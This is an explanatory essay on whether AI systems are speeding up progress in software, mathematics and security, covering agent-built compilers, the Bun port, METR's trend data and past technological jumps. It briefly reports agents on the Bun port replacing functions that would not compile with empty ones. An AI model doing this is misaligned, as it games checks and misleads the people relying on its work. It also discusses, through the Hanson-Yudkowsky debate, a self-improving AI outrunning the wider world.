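*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran in early 2026. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's newest model, write a C compiler from scratch without internet access. Each copy chose a task and created a small file to stop the others from taking it, then wrote the code, merged it with the other copies' work and started again. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they had produced 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000.

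The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to run on three families of processor. It passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard suites. Earlier models in the same series had barely managed a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project.

Carlini also lists many defects. The compiler couldn't produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on an ordinary PC, so it called GCC to do that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The compiler also failed on some projects. Towards the end, new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked, and Carlini tried to fix several of the limitations but did not fully succeed. Later models may well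 overcome these defects.

Established compilers have defects too. *GapForge* (2026), a study that used a language model to write test programs, tested recent versions of GCC and LLVM and found five failures in GCC and seven in LLVM. In four of the twelve cases, the compiler produced wrong instructions without warning. But these faults were obscure, and researchers found them by deliberately testing unusual programs. Anyone who used the agents' compiler for ordinary work would soon have run into its problems.

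The compiler's most telling weakness, in judging whether the agents advanced the technology, is the speed of the programs it produced. With every optimisation switched on, they ran more slowly than programs from GCC with every optimisation switched off. If Proebsting's factor of four holds for GCC, they were more than four times slower than GCC's best. The agents had written a great deal of working code very cheaply, but they made no advance in program speed, which compiler researchers have spent decades improving. Bootstrapping couldn't have helped either, since the compiler is written in Rust and translates only C, so it can't compile itself.

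The agents started with no code, but they relied heavily on other people's work. Carlini had to find high-quality test suites written by others, and spent most of the effort on tests and feedback. Carlini also had the agents use static single assignment, a form of intermediate code in which each variable receives a value only once. IBM researchers developed it in the 1980s. Opus 4.6 had also learned from a vast amount of published text and code, very probably including the source code of existing compilers.

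GCC became essential when the agents began compiling Linux. Until then they had worked on separate failing tests, but Linux is one enormous program, so all 16 agents hit the same error, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, in effect doing the work of one agent. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the resulting Linux worked, the files that the new compiler couldn't handle were among those GCC had compiled. If it failed, the problem was in the new compiler's share, and an agent could narrow it down by giving more of those files to GCC. Different agents could then work on different errors. A group trying to write the world's first C compiler, or one better than any in existence, would have had no such reference for the new parts.

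Lattner, the co-founder of LLVM, reviewed the compiler and was generally impressed, according to a summary by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Lattner sees AI coding as the automation of implementation, which makes design and long-term care of a project more important. He lists rewriting and translating existing programs among the tasks that AI is taking over.

### Moving Bun to another language

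A much larger translation followed in May 2026, when Sumner, who created Bun, tested whether a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, could move the whole program from Zig to Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was an employee writing about the company's own product before its release. Bun itself had begun as a translation. In 2021 Sumner converted part of esbuild, a tool for processing JavaScript, from Go to Zig by hand, then spent a year writing the first version of Bun around it.

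For the move to Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had it write the answers down as a guide. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another made the corrections. None of the code worked at first, and at one stage the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days it took and changed the instructions when something went wrong, such as when some copies were replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones.

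The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, which would make the agents about 33 times as fast in calendar time. At $200,000 a year each, the engineers would have cost $600,000, a little under four times as much as the agents. This comparison leaves out Sumner's own time, and the estimate is one person's judgement about a project that Sumner says the team would never have undertaken by hand.

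Bun passed all its tests on every platform before Sumner merged the new code, but the tests missed at least 19 new faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, both languages let programmers insert checks to catch mistakes, and one check in Bun also added a file to a list. In Zig, that code ran in every version of the program. The agents chose a Rust check that doesn't run in the version users get, so the file was never added, and a feature that updates web pages during development broke. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

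The move to Rust also fixed 128 existing bugs. In one test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. The program became about 20 per cent smaller and 2 to 5 per cent faster, a speed gain of about what Proebsting's rate would give in a year. Sumner attributes much of this to Rust's automatic clean-up and to optimisations in Rust and LLVM, although the team did some of the work separately. The agents let Bun use improvements that other people had already made, at a price that made the move worthwhile.

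There is some outside evidence that the Rust version of Bun works. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used it since June, and Willison found signs of an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of the tool. When Sumner published the account in July, eight weeks after merging the code, the public could get the new Bun only as a preview.

The C compiler and the Bun port both depended heavily on existing work:

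| What the agents needed | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of correct behaviour | The C language, with GCC as a guide to the details | 535,496 lines of Zig |
| Tests | Existing compiler test suites, and programs such as Linux and SQLite | Bun's own suite, with over a million checks |
| A working program to compare with | GCC | The Zig version of Bun |
| Tools and libraries | Rust's compiler and standard library, GCC's assembler and linker | Rust's compiler, LLVM, and libraries such as Safari's JavaScript engine |

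Bun's tests were especially convenient because they were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked equally well whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust.

A thought experiment in Chiang's essay closely resembles the Bun port. Chiang imagines an AI that is as capable as an average programmer but works a hundred times faster, writing 100,000 lines of code a day where a person would write a thousand. The agents on Bun added about a million lines in 11 days, or roughly 92,000 a day. Chiang argues that such an AI could write a program the size of Windows XP in a year but would still be far from creating an AI more intelligent than itself, because that would take a research breakthrough. The Bun port doesn't test this argument, because the agents were translating a program that already worked.

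## Measuring how fast a community improves a technology

Sumner estimates that the agents that moved Bun to Rust worked about 33 times as fast as three engineers would have. That is the speed of one job, and JavaScript tools as a whole might still be improving no faster than before. To find out, a researcher needs the baseline rate (how fast the technology was improving before anyone used the AI system) and enough later data to see a difference.

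### Setting a baseline

A baseline starts with a measure that people have recorded the same way for many years. The measure should hold hardware fixed, because otherwise a speedup from a new processor could be mistaken for an improvement in software. The researcher fits a trend to the years before AI systems came into use, extends it, and checks whether later results lie above it. On a logarithmic scale, a steady percentage gain appears as a straight line and an acceleration as an upward bend. Proebsting's compiler estimate can't show whether progress accelerated, because it gives only an average over 36 years.

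Most series have fast and slow stretches, so it is easy to see bends that mean nothing. To guard against this, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several kinds of curve to past data and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. A flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit the past, but it should predict new data better than a straight line only if the bend is real. Three of the four measures of AI models' abilities showed strong evidence of acceleration. We can't tell from this how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research, since people and computing power also went into the models.

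Two older studies show how much baselines vary. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) estimated that in fields such as chess, factoring and machine learning, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) found that about half of 113 algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved enormously. An average over all algorithms is therefore a poor baseline for any particular one.

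### Chess and planning software

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published on 14 August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for changes of slope in public records from computing, security and mathematics, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. They call their readings "very loose observations". AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect that some mistakes remain.

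The cleanest data series is for Stockfish, a free chess program. A third party has every development version play 20,000 games against the same older version, on one machine and with the same time limit. The results are in Elo, a rating scale on which a player with a 50-point lead scores about 57 per cent against the weaker side. Stockfish gained about 675 Elo from 2013 to 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. Developers credited a language model in only one change to the main program, which made it 0.6 per cent faster.

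If AI had doubled Stockfish's usual pace of improvement from January, the program would have gained about 30 extra rating points by mid-August. Luck over 20,000 games shifts a recent version's rating by only a few points, so a doubling should be detectable. An increase of 10 or 20 per cent would be much harder to detect.

Gurobi is a commercial program for planning problems in which some answers must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Its record is less informative. The company tests each yearly release on the same machine and the same problems. From 2022 to 2025 the gains were 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent, which compound to a factor of 1.4. At that rate, the program's speed would double in a little over eight years. Grace reported that some programs of this kind roughly doubled in speed each year, so progress seems to have slowed. Gurobi did not credit AI in any of the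 four release announcements. If AI doubled the average gain, the next release would be about 18 per cent faster, which is not far above the two best recent years, so it would take several such releases to establish a change.

### Two contests in training speed

METR also followed two public contests in which entrants train a small AI model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. In the nanoGPT contest, the model has to predict text. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, by METR (2026), counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6.

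Much of this progress was catching up, so the contest has no obvious baseline. Training time fell by a factor of 31 in 22 months, halving about every four and a half months. Measured from GPT-2 in 2019, it halved about every nine months. Progress nearly stopped between January and August 2025 and has been regular since September. The recent pace is an acceleration compared with the quiet months but a slowdown compared with 2024.

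By August, five records credited an AI system. METR had examined the first four in April and found none that rested on a deep new idea, though they were not clearly different from recent human records. One system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Each of the first four records also credits a person. Nobody has published how much computing power the agents used or how often they failed.

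The community's effort was surprisingly small. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR put the human work at roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent of speed-up, most of it spent on ideas that failed, and stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. By then the total speed-up had reached a factor of 33, or about 350 successive gains of 1 per cent. At 16 hours each, those gains would have taken 5,600 hours, about three years of work for one person. A company could easily give its agents far more time than that.

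*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a similar effort on a branch of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Over two weeks, two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. But when Prime Intellect later compared newer models, the human record stood at 2,600 steps, and the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726. This shows that an agent's lead can be brief when people keep improving their entries, but it is weak evidence about unaided humans, because the people who set the new record may have used AI themselves.

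In the second contest, the model has to sort small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories with 94 per cent accuracy. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record from 2.59 seconds to about 2.0, a gain METR found unremarkable compared with earlier ones. The contest has not yet recognised a later claim of 1.828 seconds using Claude Fable, and there are doubts about whether the program follows the intent of the rules.

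### The matrix-multiplication exponent

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be cut into blocks and the method used again inside each block, which lowers the power of n from 3 to about 2.807. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the exponent. It can't be less than 2 because just writing down the answer takes about n² steps, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains.

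By 1990, mathematicians had lowered the proven upper limit on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.3755. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.371339 in 2024. In August 2026, METR reported no acceleration and noted that humans had proved every improvement, but results involving AI soon made both statements outdated. Later that month, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reached 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, using an optimisation method they designed and AlphaEvolve refined. In October, OpenAI published a proof by an unreleased AI model that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

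That last fall, of 0.121, is about 50 times as large as the six human improvements combined. At the pace of 2010 to 2024, it would have taken about 700 years. The comparison slightly overstates the model's achievement, because the earlier work had been pursuing the last gains from one method, but no other series in METR's collection has shown a comparable improvement since.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a more explicit version of the proof, which also makes it easier to see where the method stops. It obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, where c is a whole number that the designer chooses, but it has to lengthen the inputs slightly. Balancing the gain against this cost allows any exponent above

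3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, which is better than the August record. With c = 100 it gives 2.261, and as c grows further it approaches 2.25 without going below it. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, prove that no combination of the ingredients in their version of the proof can do better. So the model improved the technology a lot in one step, and the next improvement will need a new idea. Whether the rate of improvement has changed depends on how soon that idea comes.

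The model also drew on a lot of earlier work. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists techniques that the model reused, including a mathematical framework that Strassen published in 1988. The result won't speed up any actual program, either. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would be faster only on matrices far larger than anyone could use.

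### What a count of security flaws measures

The sharpest rises in METR's study are in reported security flaws, which are software mistakes that an attacker could exploit. cURL, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had 9 reported flaws in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. That date is the 175th day of the year, so the same pace for a full year would give 36 × 365/175, or about 75. The full-year figures for the other projects in the table are calculated the same way.

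| Project | Flaws reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Full year at that pace | Multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 75 | 8.3 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 66 | 11 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 578 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 3,154 | 2.5 |

The number of flaws reported in cURL depends on how many hours people and machines spend searching, how many flaws they find per hour, and what share they disclose. An eightfold rise in reports therefore does not show that searchers have become eight times better at finding flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that searchers spent 900 hours on cURL in 2025 and found one flaw every 100 hours, for a total of nine. They could reach 75 flaws by searching for 7,500 hours at the same rate, or by searching for 900 hours and finding one every 12 hours. The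 second would be a large improvement in skill, while the first might only mean that somebody paid for more searching. Cheap AI agents make longer searches easier to afford, which is useful but different from an improvement in skill.

Some details suggest that both effort and skill changed. Only 15 of the 36 cURL reports show signs of AI involvement, and for 14 of those the sign is that the finder works for an AI security company. The other 21 reports are equivalent to 44 in a full year, almost five times the 2025 total. Perhaps many finders used AI without mentioning it, or perhaps news of AI-driven attacks made everyone search harder. The increase includes more serious flaws, with those rated above low severity rising from 2 to 14, though 11 of the 14 show no sign of AI involvement.

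The timing of disclosure also affects Microsoft's figures, which count a flaw when the company fixes and announces it, possibly long after someone found it. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of flaws that attackers have used rose 10 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of all reported flaws rose 45 per cent. Attackers can start using a flaw months or years after it is reported, so the gap may partly close.

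A burst of reports may also use up the supply of findable flaws. If cURL contains 200 flaws that today's methods can find, reporting 75 a year would exhaust them in under three years.

### Counting progress in mathematics

Mathematics has no unit of progress, so METR began with lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. Thirteen of the 100 problems on one such list, Ben Green's, have solutions dated from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Across five lists, METR found three problems that AI had helped solve in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a question about systems of polynomials that Stephen Smale had put on a list in 1998. METR regards this as weak evidence of acceleration because so few problems are involved.

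The mathematician Paul Erdős left many more problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. The number of solutions has risen sharply in 2026, but it also rose in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain. The dates are also unreliable, because the site records when a problem's status changed, not when someone solved it. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of any solutions. A fixed list with automatic checking would avoid some of this trouble, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces one with 68 problems.

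Counting papers is easier but less useful. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint site rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Before that, there was little sign of acceleration. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined about 70,000 papers and found no clear rise in the number of theorems per paper after the release of ChatGPT. When AI reviewers checked 4,800 proofs, the error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before, although Brand had expected AI to help authors catch more mistakes.

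### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which included the matrix-multiplication proof, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, making it much larger than anything METR had counted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems, about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service.

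Green's list allows a very rough comparison. Mathematicians solved a little under 2 per cent of it a year. At that rate, they would solve about 74 of 4,000 problems a year and take about three years to solve 234. The true figure could be far from this, because Green chose his problems with care and nobody outside OpenAI knows what most of the 4,000 were. Some may have been open only because no one had tried them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Other researchers could then see how many of the same problems mathematicians solve over the next few years, which would be a much better baseline.

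Not all the results were checked equally thoroughly. About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Infobae still gave that figure in late November. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The concern is with the results that still lack Lean proofs.

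Even with a Lean proof, someone still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI had published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow the previous month. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. The checks on the matrix-multiplication result are more reassuring, because within four weeks Pass and the Amsterdam group of Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam had each worked through the proof and published their own versions.

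METR's conclusion of "some acceleration" now looks too cautious for mathematics. Even if half of the claimed full solutions failed, more than 100 would remain, from one model in one release. That is good evidence that a single system, run as many times as its owner likes, can solve problems on lists like Green's faster than mathematicians had been solving them. Because other people have to understand a result before they can build on it, this isn't yet evidence that mathematics as a whole is moving faster by the same factor.

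### Why the fields differ

METR suggests four possible reasons why flaw-hunting grew rapidly while optimisation didn't. The simplest is spending. Anthropic, for example, pledged up to $100 million of credits for using one of its models to find and fix flaws, and nobody has offered the chess program Stockfish anything comparable. Someone could test this explanation by funding a large effort to improve chess software, which should produce a burst of gains if spending is the reason.

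Finding security flaws may also be easier for language models than improving the chess program Stockfish. A model looking for flaws succeeds if it finds any one of many mistakes, including mistakes in code that nobody has read for years. A change to Stockfish has to improve a program that its developers have been tuning for more than a decade. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can test a chess program as readily as an attack.

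Poor data could be hiding an acceleration in progress on the Erdős problems, but it doesn't explain the flat line for Stockfish, which has the best data.

METR still finds the result puzzling. In January 2026 one research group reported new records on all five optimisation problems it had tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. If records are so easy to set, the long-running series should have moved. Selection may be part of the explanation. In a July discussion of such reports, METR (2026) points out that people publish successes more often than failures, and that it is hard to tell how much human effort a given gain would have taken. A group may also set five records once and be unable to do so again the next month.

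### When laboratories keep results private

The remaining explanation is secrecy. A laboratory that finds a way to train models twice as fast has good reason not to tell its competitors, and the public nanoGPT record will not change. Companies sometimes announce a gain without the details needed to reproduce it. For instance, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had run a training process that made the company's models generate text over 15 per cent more efficiently. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models, so outside contributors may have weaker tools for this work than the company's own staff.

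A flat public series on AI training can therefore show only that publicly available AI tools have not greatly changed the pace of public work. Progress inside Anthropic or OpenAI could be faster, and only measurements made there can reveal it. Secrecy is a much less convincing explanation for a flat series for Stockfish or Gurobi, since an AI laboratory gains little by hiding a better chess program.

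Even a complete public record could fail to show a change in productivity. If Stockfish's volunteers now get their usual 50 Elo a year from half as many hours, AI has doubled what an hour of their work achieves, but the chart looks the same. Alternatively, AI may only be making up for the fact that improvements tend to need more and more researchers as a technology matures.

The matrix-multiplication record shows how quickly a flat series can mislead. In September, OpenAI said that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but did not say which, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The best public upper bound on the exponent was still 2.371177, and outsiders could not tell whether the proof of 2.25 already existed.

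## Comparing past cases of acceleration by one team or system

OpenAI's proof moved the matrix-multiplication exponent about as far as 700 years of work at the earlier pace would have. A few other technologies have jumped that far. Their histories give a rough idea of how often such jumps happen, how much of the credit belongs to one team, and whether faster progress follows.

### How often technologies jump

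The main evidence is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey last revised substantially in 2020. The researchers started by asking for candidate cases, and AI Impacts (2019) reports around ninety suggestions, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora. The finished survey covers 21 areas of technology. In each area, the researchers looked for measures with usable historical data, such as the longest bridge span or the fastest Atlantic crossing, which gave them 38 trends.

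The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit rise would normally have taken 100 years but took 5, so the jump is worth 95 years. The researchers counted every jump of more than 10 years and called those of more than 100 years "large". Then they judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real break.

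They found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and clear, and these came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun from the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor. On average, large and clear jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend.

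Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and clear jump. That share is much too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends in which somebody suspected a jump. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post supposes, the share falls to 8 per cent.

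The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Compared with steady exponential growth in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that warships had been growing at an accelerating rate. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

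A record can also jump when the underlying technology has improved gradually. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but none could fly far enough to compete with ships. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record for crossing the Atlantic reflected all those years of small improvements at once. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber, so their jump owed a great deal to everyone who had been improving aircraft.

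Some jumps seem to depend on particular people. The first transatlantic cable failed after about a month in 1858, and eight years passed before another worked, mostly because the project lacked support. Cyrus Field led all five attempts, put in his own money and kept founding new companies. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years. But any working cable would have been much faster than a ship, so Field affected the date of the jump much more than its size.

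Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of the 15 a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A jump may therefore be better evidence of a new rate than the distinction between levels and rates suggests, though Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. The rate can also change without a clear jump at the start, as it did when the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press.

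None of this shows how much a team spent or how much it drew on others' work. Four cases are documented well enough to examine what sped up, by how much, what new inputs were added, and what the wider community had already supplied. It also helps to know how long the leader stayed ahead, because an advance that would have taken centuries at the earlier rate may put the leader only months ahead of its nearest rival.

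### Engelbart's laboratory

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed using computers to make people better at solving hard problems. Designing better computer tools is one such problem, so Engelbart had his laboratory's staff build the tools and use them for all their own work. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes this "bootstrap" group's recursive task as making itself more effective at its own task. Twelve screens shared one computer, on which the staff kept their plans, programs, notes and reports. They also wrote their own programming languages and compilers so they could change the system quickly.

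At a conference in San Francisco in December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing, all far ahead of their time. It is much harder to say how much faster the group itself worked. In its own experiments, people selected things on a screen faster and more accurately with the mouse than with a light pen or a joystick, but pointing is a very small part of research. The Doug Engelbart Institute attributes much of the laboratory's inventiveness to everyone there working with the new tools. This is plausible, but the institute carries on Engelbart's work, and a real test would need a similar group without the tools.

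The inputs grew too. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) reports that military agencies increased their funding after 1963 and that the team had about 30 members by 1969. The Computer History Museum says the team peaked at 50 members. Others had supplied the computers, the display screens and the idea of time-sharing, which lets many users work on one machine.

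*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an exchange of blog posts from November 2008 in which this laboratory serves as a test case. Hanson asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and continues until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

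Hanson thinks Engelbart came closer to such a plan than anyone else, although Engelbart never aimed to take over the world. Engelbart recognised early that computers were unusually good for building better computer tools, foresaw many of those tools in detail, and ran a skilled team for years. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced almost nobody. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up in a large community of makers and users. Since the plan failed for Engelbart, Hanson questions whether it would work for a single AI or a small team of AIs.

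Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Suppose a compiler makes itself 20 per cent faster and uses the time it saves to look for more optimisations. If each further round adds only a fifth of the previous gain, the total never passes 25 per cent. Engelbart's tools made it easier to move text around, but they didn't make his staff better at thinking of ideas. If typing accounts for only a tenth as much of the work of writing as Engelbart assumed, an expected gain of 20 per cent falls to 2 per cent. Yudkowsky says the result would have been different if using the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ.

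Yudkowsky also argues that a group in Engelbart's position gets most of its progress from outside. If a company creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its own staff 50 per cent more productive speeds up its technology by only half a per cent. The company cannot improve the chips it buys or the research it reads. To advance much faster than the rest of the world, it would have to do most of that work itself, which a few dozen engineers could not do. An AI that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work would be less limited by outside progress.

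Yudkowsky guessed that computers make an office worker 10 per cent more productive. Hanson objects that the gain is far larger, and asks why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Neither has a measurement of how much faster the laboratory worked. Both explanations are consistent with its failure, so it can't show which is right.

More ordinary problems also contributed. Bardini and Friedewald report that several of the system's builders left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. Engelbart hoped to win users over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but his sponsors and the other laboratories showed little interest. His mail system never spread beyond his laboratory, while simpler, less powerful programs spread more widely. In 1972 he made all staff attend weekly discussion groups on personal and organisational development, which caused a crisis.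 Hanson's test case therefore combines a weak loop with bad luck and some bad management. Copies of an AI model would not leave for another employer, but their owner could still misjudge what other people wanted.

The same exchange discusses EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s that could modify itself. It solved problems by following rules of thumb and could rewrite those rules, including the ones for making new rules. For instance, it replaced "investigate extreme cases" with a rule to look at cases close to the extremes. EURISKO designed fleets that beat human players at a war game, and it also worked on circuit design. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped to prune its rules. Yudkowsky blames a lack of insight. Lenat blamed a lack of everyday knowledge, and he spent decades building Cyc, a vast collection of such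 knowledge. A present-day language model starts with much more of both, so EURISKO's failure is weak evidence about what such a model could do.

### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb is the standard example of a concentrated team achieving what looked impossible. According to Grace, chemists took about a thousand years to raise the energy that explosives release per unit of weight from roughly 0.5 to 2 times that of TNT. The atomic bomb raised it to about 4,500 times in 1945.

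A rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings, or some 5,600 years at that pace. Using the detailed data, AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the earlier progress had instead been linear, at 0.0015 units a year, the same jump would equal three million years of progress. The jump was extraordinary by any of these estimates, but none of them is a useful measure of how fast the team worked.

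Much of the size of the jump came from physics. Splitting atomic nuclei releases vastly more energy than any chemical reaction, and a chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of material to sustain itself, so nobody could start with a bomb slightly better than TNT and refine it. A slower team would have produced a similar jump later. The huge investment brought the date forward, though it is unclear by how much. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, with help from spies and from the knowledge that such a bomb could work. Britain followed in 1952.

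The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars at the time, which Grace puts at 23 billion in 2018 money, and employed some 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb. Even far better physicists would have needed most of the other spending, because somebody still had to build the plants and wait for them to produce enough material.

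The project started from published science. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting. By the spring of 1939 physicists in Paris and New York had published evidence that each split releases more neutrons, which could split further nuclei. Nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared by the end of that year, according to a review article. Physicists in Britain and America stopped publishing only after that. The project then recruited people trained at universities in several countries. Chiang asks how large a population it takes to produce such a team.

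AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were not obviously cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive effect, though its evidence on cost is weak.

### Celera and the public genome project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as an international public effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced that a new company, soon called Celera, would do it within three years. They expected to spend around 300 million dollars, while the public project had a budget of 3 billion. The race is a rare chance to compare one organisation with a community working on the same problem at the same time.

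Sequencing machines could read only about 500 letters in a row, so both sides had to break the DNA into fragments, read them and fit them together where they overlapped. They did it differently:

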